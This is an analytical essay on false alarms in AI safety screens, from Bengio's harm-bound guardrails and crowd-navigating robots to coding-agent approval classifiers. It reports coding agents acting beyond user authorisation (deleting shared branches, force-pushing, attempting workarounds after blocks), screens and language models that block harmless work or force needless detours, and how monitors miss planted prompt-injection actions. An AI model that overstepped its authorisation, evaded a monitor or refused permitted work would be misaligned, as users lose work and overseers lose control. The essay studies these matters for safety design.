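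The product rule can also reject very safe actions. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.999 and gives an action a 0.01% chance of harm, for a product of about 0.0001. A rival theory with a weight of 0.001 and a harm estimate of 90% has a product of 0.0009. The rule therefore uses the rival's estimate and rejects an action that is almost certainly harmless.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

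In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio argues that safety tests are only spot checks. A system that passes them may still be dangerous, because real use differs from the test or the system recognises that it is being tested. A bound calculated for each action would also apply in situations that no test covered.

Such a guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, because an estimate below the true probability might let the screen pass an action that exceeds the threshold. Since nobody knows the true theory, the estimate must be at least as high as the probability of harm under every theory that might be true, so it will usually be too high. Better engineering can reduce the overestimation by ruling out theories, but some will remain as long as plausible theories disagree about harm.

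*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some precisely defined policies on what a language model may output, no algorithm can decide every case. Under such a policy, a screen that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. This holds even without uncertainty about the world, but the proof does not show how often a screen would block permissible outputs in practice.

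Bengio adds that more computing power brings a system's estimates closer to the exact posterior, so this kind of screen could improve as AI becomes more powerful. Keeping unlikely theories on the shortlist can also protect against tampering. The theories "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded" predict the same data until someone tampers with the records. If both remain on the shortlist, the screen can reject the first act of tampering, provided its designers count tampering as harm.

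The main objection is that the bound does not limit how much a screen can overestimate harm. A screen that assigned every action a 100% probability of harm would satisfy it. Bengio lists "moderate overcautiousness" first among his open problems, asking whether a screen can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. One suggestion in the 2024 version of the paper was to give the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

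The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among those considered. Adding theories makes this more likely but leaves less prior weight for each, so α has to fall. With twenty possible features instead of ten, the bandit would have over a million theories, and α would have to be about a thousand times lower. A realistic model of an office would need far more theories. The screen would also have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, and a planner might find actions whose harm the network underestimates. An operator could then have to deal with the false alarms without getting the guarantee. At present the proposal makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible and refusing to act would do little harm.

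### LawZero's guardrail work

Bengio has continued this research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the central idea of this work, "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and could screen the actions of other AI systems. The proposed screen also applies the veto to ambiguous safety rules, flagging an action if any plausible reading predicts harm. A rule against deleting records that "may be needed" has several plausible readings, and the screen would apply the strictest.

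*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more formal safety case. It describes a screen that compares the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds it. The screen withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by α or more. This α is a threshold on harm, like C in the earlier paper, and is unrelated to a shortlist of theories.

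For small risks, this rule depends on the ratio of the new risk to the old one. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69. Designers set a floor below which changes in probability don't count, but if both the floor and the threshold are low, the screen will block outputs that add negligible risk.

The new screen uses an approximation of the posterior, which averages over theories, so it is closer to the posterior predictive screen in the bandit experiment than to the shortlist screen. It should therefore raise fewer false alarms at a comparable threshold, but its guarantee is different. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior's predictions, which may be wrong. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose screened outputs still add too much risk.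 They measure added risk against a system that withholds everything, so a screen that never released an output would count as perfectly safe. They assume that withholding is the cautious choice and acknowledge that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis.

In its announcement of the paper, LawZero stated that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Its argument is about how the predictor is trained. A screen with a low threshold still blocks some harmless actions, however accurate its probabilities are.

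LawZero has not published a false-positive rate for such a screen. In late November 2026, its research page still described guardrails as something it expected Scientist AI to provide, and none of the papers listed there measured how often safe actions were wrongly rejected. The bandit experiment comes closest to such a measurement, since the cheating screen shows how much the agent could have earned at the same threshold without overestimates. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that attaches to existing commercial models. Developers will need a direct measurement of wrongful rejections before they can judge that product.

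Other researchers have measured some of these effects in existing screens. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested screens that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. Relying more on the forecasts did not consistently improve safety and sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed. The forecasts were also less reliable further into the future. Sun and colleagues found that agents without a defence rarely refused the benign tasks in AgentHarm, but every defence they tested raised refusals substantially. Much of the lost performance came from these refusals rather than from failures on tasks the agents attempted.

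## Robots whose planners judge too many paths unsafe

The cautious screen in the bandit experiment often rejected all ten arms, so the game ended before the first pull. Robots that move through crowds can get stuck in a similar way. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner rejects every path ahead as too likely to cause a collision, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. A usable path typically exists, so at least one rejection is a false alarm.

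### How predictions fill the free space

People will have moved by the time a robot reaches them, so its planner has to predict where each person will be at each future moment. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a common starting point, the Kalman filter. It represents a prediction as a best guess and a covariance, which measures the uncertainty around that guess. When the filter predicts ahead without new observations, the covariance changes at each step according to

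Σ(t+1) = A Σ(t) Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ.

Σ(t) is the covariance t steps ahead. A is the model of motion, which turns uncertainty about a person's speed into uncertainty about their later position. W is the covariance of the random changes a person may make during one step, and F describes how those changes affect position and speed. The second term adds uncertainty at every step, and no observation removes it.

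Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot along a walkway 6 metres wide, each in the middle of one half. The planner's estimates of each person's sideways position and speed have standard deviations of 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second. The planner also assumes that the sideways speed changes randomly each second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. It treats the band within two standard deviations of its best estimate of each person's position as occupied. This band has about a 95% probability of containing the person.

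| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Width of each band | Gap between the bands | Gap along each wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m | 0.4 m | 2.6 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 | 0.22 m | 0.9 m | 2.1 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 | 0.46 m | 1.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | none | none |

If the robot will meet the pair in three seconds, the planner rejects every path past them because each one runs through a band. Yet if the two people keep walking, the gap between them will be more than 2 metres. With four people spread evenly across the walkway, the bands would cover it within two seconds.

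### Why better forecasts of each person are not enough

One remedy is to make the bands narrower. Some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others held the covariance at the level of measurement noise, reasoning that the robot will observe people again and replan before it reaches them. In the example, the second approach would keep each band 0.4 metres wide and leave a gap of 2.6 metres.

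Trautman shows the limits of this approach by supposing that the forecast is perfect. A planner scores a path for the robot, written f^R, by its expected cost:

J(f^R) = ∫ c(f^R, f) p(f | z) df

Here f stands for the paths of all n people and z for what the robot has observed so far. The function c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. With a perfect forecast, only one set of paths has any probability, so the integral reduces to the cost of f^R given those paths. The robot must still fit its own path into the space they leave, and a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap, however accurate the forecast. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed area, so the cost of the best remaining path rises with n. An ordinary forecast doesn't lower this cost, because uncertainty spreads people's possible positions over even more of the area.

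Trautman's argument shows that better individual forecasts can't prevent freezing in every crowd. But his conclusion that individual prediction and its uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing seems too strong, because he also accepts that better forecasts prevent it in crowds below a certain density.

The forecast in this argument is perfect only if people walk the same paths whatever the robot does. In reality, people step aside for a robot, and an accurate forecast would include this. More precise knowledge of people's habits doesn't correct a planner that leaves this response out.

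### How cooperation reopens paths

Pedestrians get through dense crowds by making room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everyone's paths together:

p(f^R, f | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f^R, f) ∏ p(f^i | z^i)

The product multiplies the separate forecasts for each person and the robot, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The function ψ reduces the weight of any combination of paths in which two parties come close together. For each pair at each moment, it contributes the factor

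1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two parties in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at three times that distance.

Suppose two people are due to be 1 metre apart at some moment, with the robot midway between them, and that h and the standard deviation of each person's forecast are both 0.5 metres. If both people hold their course, the factors for the three pairs are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.87, which multiply to 0.14. If each person moves half a metre aside, the factors multiply to 0.75. Each person is then one standard deviation from the predicted path, which multiplies the weight by 0.61 twice, giving 0.28. The combination in which people make room is therefore about twice as probable as the one in which they don't, so the robot can again plan a path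 between them. It takes the first step of the most probable combination, observes what people do and repeats the calculation.

This method depends on people's willingness to yield. Trautman rejects a simpler model in which everyone always gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, a person who keeps walking straight is evidence against cooperation, and as the robot gets closer this evidence outweighs the initial assumption that the person will cooperate. But by then the robot has moved further into the crowd than a more cautious one would have. The method therefore has a greater risk of misses but produces fewer false alarms.

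Trautman first tested the planners on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich, with the robot replacing one pedestrian in each of ten tests. The planner that forecast each person separately took paths about 6% longer than the pedestrians' own, while the cooperative planner's were about 2% shorter. The longer paths were not reliably safer. In one test, the separate-forecast planner passed within 8 pixels of someone, closer than any other planner or pedestrian came. A person's shoulders were about 13 pixels wide in the video. However, the recorded people could not react to the robot and had already made room for the pedestrian it replaced, so the footage favoured the cooperative planner, whose paths depended on people making room.

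### 488 runs through a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a robot among people who could react to it, in lunchtime crowds at a university cafeteria. The robot wore a sun hat and had roughly the bulk of a human torso, because customers had overlooked a smaller version. It had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, which would take 20 seconds at its top speed of 0.3 metres per second. At its densest, the crowd reached about one person per square metre, with people standing shoulder to shoulder.

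An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it, and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, including people's likely destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, including people's likely destinations | 108 | 19% |
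| Reactive, straight ahead only | 80 | 0% |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | 0% |

The separate-forecast planner modeled each individual better than the simpler cooperative planner did, since it accounted for which food counters people might be heading for. It was still unsafe more than twice as often, which supports the claim that, in a crowd, modeling cooperation matters more than modeling each person in detail.

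The reactive planner worked most like a screen with a hard stop. About ten times a second, it estimated the probability of a collision at each of several speeds, discarded any speed with a probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest one left. If none was left, the robot stood still. It was never unsafe, but its crossing time rose more than proportionally with crowd density. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. The cooperative planner that included destinations was nearly as fast as the human controllers at most densities, so the crowd was passable and much of the reactive planner's waiting was unnecessary.

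The separate-forecast planner could steer in any direction, so its false alarms had a different effect. Trautman and colleagues explain that it had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd and tried to creep along the walls. The robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this without risking a collision, and many runs failed. Over half of this planner's runs were unsafe at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above, and over 80% were unsafe at 0.55 and above. The cooperative planner with destinations kept its share of unsafe runs below 30% up to a density of 0.65, but both planners failed consistently above 0.8.

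If this explanation is right, false alarms made the robot more dangerous as well as slower. A threshold rule that counts a false alarm only as lost usefulness leaves out the harm caused by the path the robot takes in place of the one it rejected.

Standing still can also prolong the problem. Customers may not know whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off, so they have no clear reason to make room. The cooperative robot kept turning on the spot, looking for a gap, which showed people that it was trying to get past.

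Trautman was the operator in every run of the study, and his presence probably affected how the crowd behaved. The 488 runs came from about 800 attempts. The reactive planner could only go straight ahead, and a version that could steer might have frozen less often. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain the threefold difference between 63% and 19%, but the exact figures come from one robot in one room and may not hold elsewhere.

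Trautman and Patel (2020) write in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* that cooperative models had become common in this field by 2017. They compared several planners on 181 short stretches of the Zurich footage. A standard planner that did not model cooperation took a path more than 25% longer than the pedestrian's in 48% of runs, and its worst detour was 4.1 times as long as the pedestrian's path. In 24% of runs, it also came closer to someone than any two pedestrians had come to each other. The full version of Trautman and Patel's cooperative planner took such long detours in 1% of runs and came that close to someone in 5%. A planner trained by trial and error also took long detours in only 1% of runs, but it passed too close in 17%.

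### Safe chores that screens stop

Crowd planners check for collisions, which are clearly defined. A household robot also needs to avoid fires, broken dishes and other harms that depend on context, and its planner may be a language model that turns an instruction such as "make toast" into a list of actions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested how often screens interfere with such a robot's harmless tasks. They gave it 300 of these tasks in a simulated home, using GPT-4o as the planner in one set of runs and DeepSeek-V3.2 in another.

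The six screens work at different stages. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that can check either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without an image from the robot's camera. MADRA has several language models debate the instruction. RoboGuard checks the plan against formal rules and triggers replanning if it finds a violation. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot carries it out, AgentSpec against fixed rules and RoboSafe against safety conditions that a language model generates.

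The table gives percentages of the safe tasks. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a chart.

| Screen and what it checks | False alarms, GPT-4o | Completed, GPT-4o | False alarms, DeepSeek | Completed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | none | 64.8% | none | 61.9% |
| Llama Guard, instruction | 2.7% | – | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama Guard, instruction and image | 1.7% | – | 1.7% | – |
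| Llama Guard, plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 18.4% | – |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | – | – |
| EMBGuard, instruction | – | – | 18.1% | – |
| EMBGuard, plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 18.1% | 50.7% |
| MADRA, instruction | – | – | 5.7% | – |
| RoboGuard, plan | – | – | 3.3% | – |
| AgentSpec, each action | 3.4% | 63.8% | 3.7% | – |
| RoboSafe, each action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 74.9% | 20.7% |

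Llama Guard's false alarm rate was 2.68% for instructions, but 18.39% for finished plans from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 21.67% for those from GPT-4o. The rate for instructions was the same with both planners because Llama Guard checks the instruction before planning begins.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. A plan for a harmless-sounding task like making toast may tell the robot to pick up a knife, slice something and switch on an appliance. Adding the camera image to the plan check nearly halved Llama Guard's false alarms with GPT-4o, perhaps because the image mostly shows an ordinary room.

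The number of checks can't be the main reason for RoboSafe's 91%, since AgentSpec also checks every action and stopped only 3.4% of tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboSafe's generated conditions, which were overly sensitive in harmless situations. AgentSpec's low false-positive rate doesn't make it the better screen overall, since a screen that never intervened would have a rate of zero.

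Completion falls as false alarms rise because a stopped task usually stays unfinished, while the robot handles the remaining tasks as it would without a screen. If false alarms are equally likely on tasks the robot would have finished and tasks it would have failed, then

completion with the screen ≈ completion without it × (1 − false-positive rate).

For Llama Guard's plan check with GPT-4o, this gives 64.8% × 0.783, or 50.7%, close to the measured 53.0%. For EMBGuard's plan check, it gives 44.6% with GPT-4o (measured 45.8%) and 45.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2 (measured 45.2%). These matches support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms cause most of the lost work.

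RoboSafe is the exception. With GPT-4o, the formula predicts a completion rate of 5.8%, but the robot completed 11.3% of tasks, more than the 9% in which RoboSafe did not intervene. The robot must therefore have finished some tasks after an intervention, probably because RoboSafe can propose corrective actions. These recoveries made up for only a small part of the lost work.

The formula also shows that false alarms reduce completion less when the planner is weak. Llama Guard's plan check stopped 21.7% of safe tasks but reduced completion by only 11.8 percentage points, because the robot would have failed many of the stopped tasks anyway. With a planner that never failed, the same false alarms would reduce completion by the full 21.7 points. Both planners in the study are well behind the best current models, so the same screen could reduce a newer planner's completion rate by more.

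### Detours around imagined hazards

False alarms are easy to count when they stop a task, but when they only make one route look worse than another, the robot still arrives after traveling farther. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes a simple version of this in a grid world. The agent could see the whole map, but penalties it had learned from bad experiences outweighed distance, so it took long detours even though safe, shorter routes existed.

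Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, measured needless detours in robots that use language models to judge hazards. They simulated a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital, and placed one to three situations, such as a wet aisle or a queue, in each. Nine arrangements of these situations, ten pairs of start and end points and five instructions gave 450 problems per building and 1,350 in all. Some instructions named what to avoid, while others only told the robot to move "safely" or stated its task. For each problem, the researchers decided in advance which situations the robot should avoid and which it should cross.

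Their own planner, CoRS, uses one model to describe each situation in words from camera images. A second model uses the description to determine whether the situation is worth a detour. It also compares situations in pairs to determine which the robot should avoid more. CoRS then ranks the situations together with route length. If a situation ranks above route length, the robot goes around it whenever another route exists, however long. A single false alarm can therefore add almost any distance to the journey.

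The table averages the results for the three buildings. A detour is needless if the right route had none. A critical situation is one the robot must never cross, such as a worker on a ladder or an infant on the floor.

| Planner | Needless detours | Crossed a critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0% | 72% |
| Avoids all situations equally | 67% | 25% |
| Model writes the route | 17% | 58% |
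| Model picks one of three routes | 4% | 37% |
| Model scores each situation separately | 52% | 11% |
| CoRS | 38% | 2% |

Among the planners that use a model, the two that made the fewest needless detours also crossed critical situations most often. In one of them, the model wrote the route itself, and 67% of its routes were invalid. When a route was invalid, the robot took the shortest path instead, so this planner's low number of detours is little evidence of good judgment.

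The planner that avoided all flagged areas equally took the most needless detours and still crossed a critical situation in a quarter of the relevant problems. In those cases, every route crossed a flagged area. The planner could not tell a worker on a ladder from a harmless obstruction, so it chose the route with the least distance inside flagged areas. When the researchers gave a planner the correct ranking, it crossed no critical situations but took just as many needless detours.

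Most of CoRS's own false alarms came from missing information. Its descriptions included the shoppers in an aisle but not the gaps between them, or a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles beneath it. When Endo and colleagues replaced the descriptions with the accurate texts they had used to create the scenes, needless detours fell from 38.2% to 5.6%.

Using a more capable model as the judge did not reliably reduce needless detours. The standard version of CoRS used Claude Haiku 4.5. Needless detours fell to 17.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 but rose to 42.5% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was the best of the three at identifying the worse of two situations, matching the researchers' judgments in 89.6% of comparisons, against 75.5% for Haiku. However, it set the threshold for a detour too low, sending the robot around 91% of all situations, against 82% for Haiku.

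In one case, the floor was dry and the description mentioned nothing wet, but Opus 5 assumed that the description had missed a film of water too thin to see and sent the robot on a detour twice as long. The study doesn't report how many detours had such a cause. The researchers also didn't test Opus 5 with the accurate texts, which might have removed its reason to guess.

Giving the judging model more room to reason before answering did not reduce needless detours either. Endo and colleagues found that it made the model give more weight to the robot and less to the people nearby. In one case, the robot went around a puddle but not around someone crouching next to a fallen cane.

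## Coding agents whose actions are approved by a second model

When a screen stopped a household robot's task, the task usually stayed unfinished. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released screens for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. These screens let the agent look for another way to do the task after a block. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally asked the user to approve any action that their settings did not already permit. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review give that decision to a second model, which approves or denies the action before it runs.

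### Prompts that users accept without reading

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, whether or not the action looked risky. These prompts acted as a very crude screen, and nearly all of them were false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts and that many stopped paying close attention. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

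These percentages don't prove that users had stopped reading, because if nearly every action is harmless, a careful reader will also accept nearly every prompt. An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, but that wouldn't explain why they rejected the command less often after more prompts.

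Auto mode's screen blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the screen blocked in this experiment, so the comparison covers only misses.

Some users avoided the prompts altogether, and so lost the true alarms along with the false ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that frustrated Codex users switched to a mode without restrictions. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" allowed every command that began with "python". Python can run any program the agent writes, so that rule permits almost anything. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users allowed all commands and another 43% had rules much like the "python" one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

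### How auto mode screens an action

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and only the last one reaches the second model. The first tier is an allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, plus any narrow rules the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one for "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the screen.

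The second tier consists of edits to files inside the project folder. These go ahead unchecked because developers can review them afterwards with version control, software that records changes to a project. The second model screens everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The screen works in two stages. First, a fast filter, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

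At launch, the screen's instructions had more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or changes to shared systems, and a shorter list of exceptions. They also tell the model to check whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a shared server. The agent found the copies on the server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. The block is a false alarm if the user did mean the shared copies, but the request doesn't specify which copies to delete.

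The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, and the output of its tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages help prevent false alarms.

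Some false alarms occur because the screen does not see tool output. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a delete command that refers to a folder by a variable, a short name that stands for the folder's location. If the agent learned the location from an earlier command's output, the screen cannot check what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full location.

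### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic tested the screen on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It also tested the screen on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, generated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
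| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released some harmful actions that the filter had caught. Because it reconsiders only what the filter flags, adding it could not have reduced the number of harmful actions missed.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which the screen missed nine. If those 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The screen therefore appears to miss a substantial minority of overeager actions, but the rate could be one in ten or one in four. The filter alone missed 6.6%, or three or four actions, so the measured rise depends on five or six actions. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) The false-positive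 rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 52 actions weren't a random sample either. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The generated data leaks do support the general finding, since the second stage added 39 misses in 1,000 attempts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, the user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of changes, and the agent tried a "force push", which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the screen's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

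The value of the second stage depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful (Anthropic doesn't publish the actual rate). Among 100,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and adds about 10 misses, or roughly one miss for every 780 false alarms prevented. It raises precision from about 1% to 17%. This may well be worthwhile if every false alarm interrupts a person, but if a false alarm only delays the agent by a few seconds, one deleted database could easily do more harm than 780 false alarms.

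### What a denial costs

In auto mode, most false alarms cause little disruption. When the screen blocks an action, the agent receives a denial instead of the action's result. As Anthropic first described it, the denial comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

A long session might include 200 acceptable actions that the screen checks. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 55% of such sessions would end early (1 − 0.996^200) if each false alarm ended the session. If the agent can retry instead, there are 0.8 false alarms per session on average, and each adds one extra step if the agent finds another way to proceed.

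Auto mode stops and asks the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in one session. The limit is meant to catch agents that keep attempting something harmful, but false alarms count towards it too. False alarms alone would use up the 20 denials after about 235 checks of acceptable actions with only the fast filter, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore matters even when agents can easily retry, because without it long sessions would regularly stop to ask the user.

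If errors were independent, false alarms would trigger the limit of 3 consecutive blocks in only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 checks. However, a blocked agent often tries something similar next. If each retry had an even chance of being blocked for the same reason, about 18% of 200-check sessions would reach the limit.

Repeated blocks of this kind occur, and Anthropic attributes them mostly to missing information about the user's systems. By default, the screen treats only the project folder and the servers already linked to it as trusted. Anthropic lists pushes to a company's own code repositories among the most common false positives. The user can describe the trusted systems in ordinary sentences, which the screen processes along with its rules, or add a rule that allows the command.

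To authorise a single blocked action, the user can state the intention in the next message. The message must name the action, as in "force-push this branch", because a general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push. A few rules, chiefly the one against sending private data outside, apply even if the user consents. After a false alarm under one of these rules, the user can proceed only by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

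In most sessions, recent versions of Claude Code no longer give the agent a written explanation after a denial, only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The agent must then guess what was wrong, which probably makes it harder to recover from a false alarm. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, agents completed far more legitimate requests when the screen sent comments than when it gave only a verdict.

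At launch, unattended sessions ended when they reached the limit, because nobody was there to answer a prompt. In current versions, the agent keeps working past the limit, though blocked actions still don't run. False alarms no longer end these sessions, but an agent can also keep trying unsafe workarounds.

### Codex Auto-review and its approval rate

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands but can't reach the network. Only actions that need to leave the sandbox require approval, which reduces the number of checks. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch. This agent considers what the user wants, the security policy and the damage the action might do.

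Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, so auto-review reduced interruptions about 240-fold, close to the roughly 200-fold reduction they report for Codex sessions generally.

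Trębacz and colleagues report an approval rate of 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox, measured on requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, so that figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%. The users' approval doesn't establish that the requests were acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue for Auto-review partly because users approve commands they don't understand.

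The seven denials in the snapshot fit several quite different false-positive rates. The table assumes that Auto-review catches 90% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests among the 720 | Correct denials | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.97% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.47% | 51% |
| 7 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.10% | 90% |

The snapshot therefore shows that the false-positive rate was at most about 1%, and possibly far lower. Trębacz and colleagues also report an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those inside the sandbox, but that figure mostly reflects how much the sandbox permits.

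OpenAI measured misses on existing and synthetic test sets because dangerous actions were too rare in its own traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's screen caught about 83% of 52 real overeager actions and 94.3% of generated data leaks. Synthetic cases may be easier to catch, so these figures don't show which company's screen is better.

Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review's decision. Some of the misses therefore reflect disagreement about whether the test labeled the action correctly.

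On a harder set, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful runs. A run counts as caught if Auto-review would deny any action in it, so a false alarm on a harmless step would also count as a success.

### How the two designs compare

The details of Codex's side come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page stored in May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, commands under narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox permits |
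| Material for the reviewer | User's messages, agent's actions, written project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant actions and tool output |
| Reply to the agent after a denial | Usually a fixed text | A written reason |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| When the agent reaches the limit | Claude Code asks the user, if one is present | Codex interrupts the turn |

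Fewer checks mean fewer chances of a false alarm. At the snapshot's rate, 200 Codex actions lead to about 14 reviews. Even at the highest false-positive rate compatible with the snapshot, only about 13% of 200-action sessions would contain a false alarm. Following the same reasoning, OpenAI advises users whose reviewer receives too many routine requests to first extend the sandbox to cover them, for example by adding a folder that the agent may write to. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

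In a long enough session, even rare false alarms will reach the limit of 20 total denials. Codex's second limit applies only when a fifth of recent reviews end in denial, so scattered false alarms are unlikely to trigger it. Both products also let the user override a denial by allowing one retry. Codex's reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

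In May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, so Auto-review affected only people who chose it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many people who now encounter auto mode's false alarms therefore never chose to use it.

Anthropic's August post gives no new false-positive rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, but it doesn't separate correct denials from false alarms. The figure therefore can't establish Anthropic's claim that the screen is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. If the false-positive rate is 0.4%, a session with 26 checks of acceptable actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

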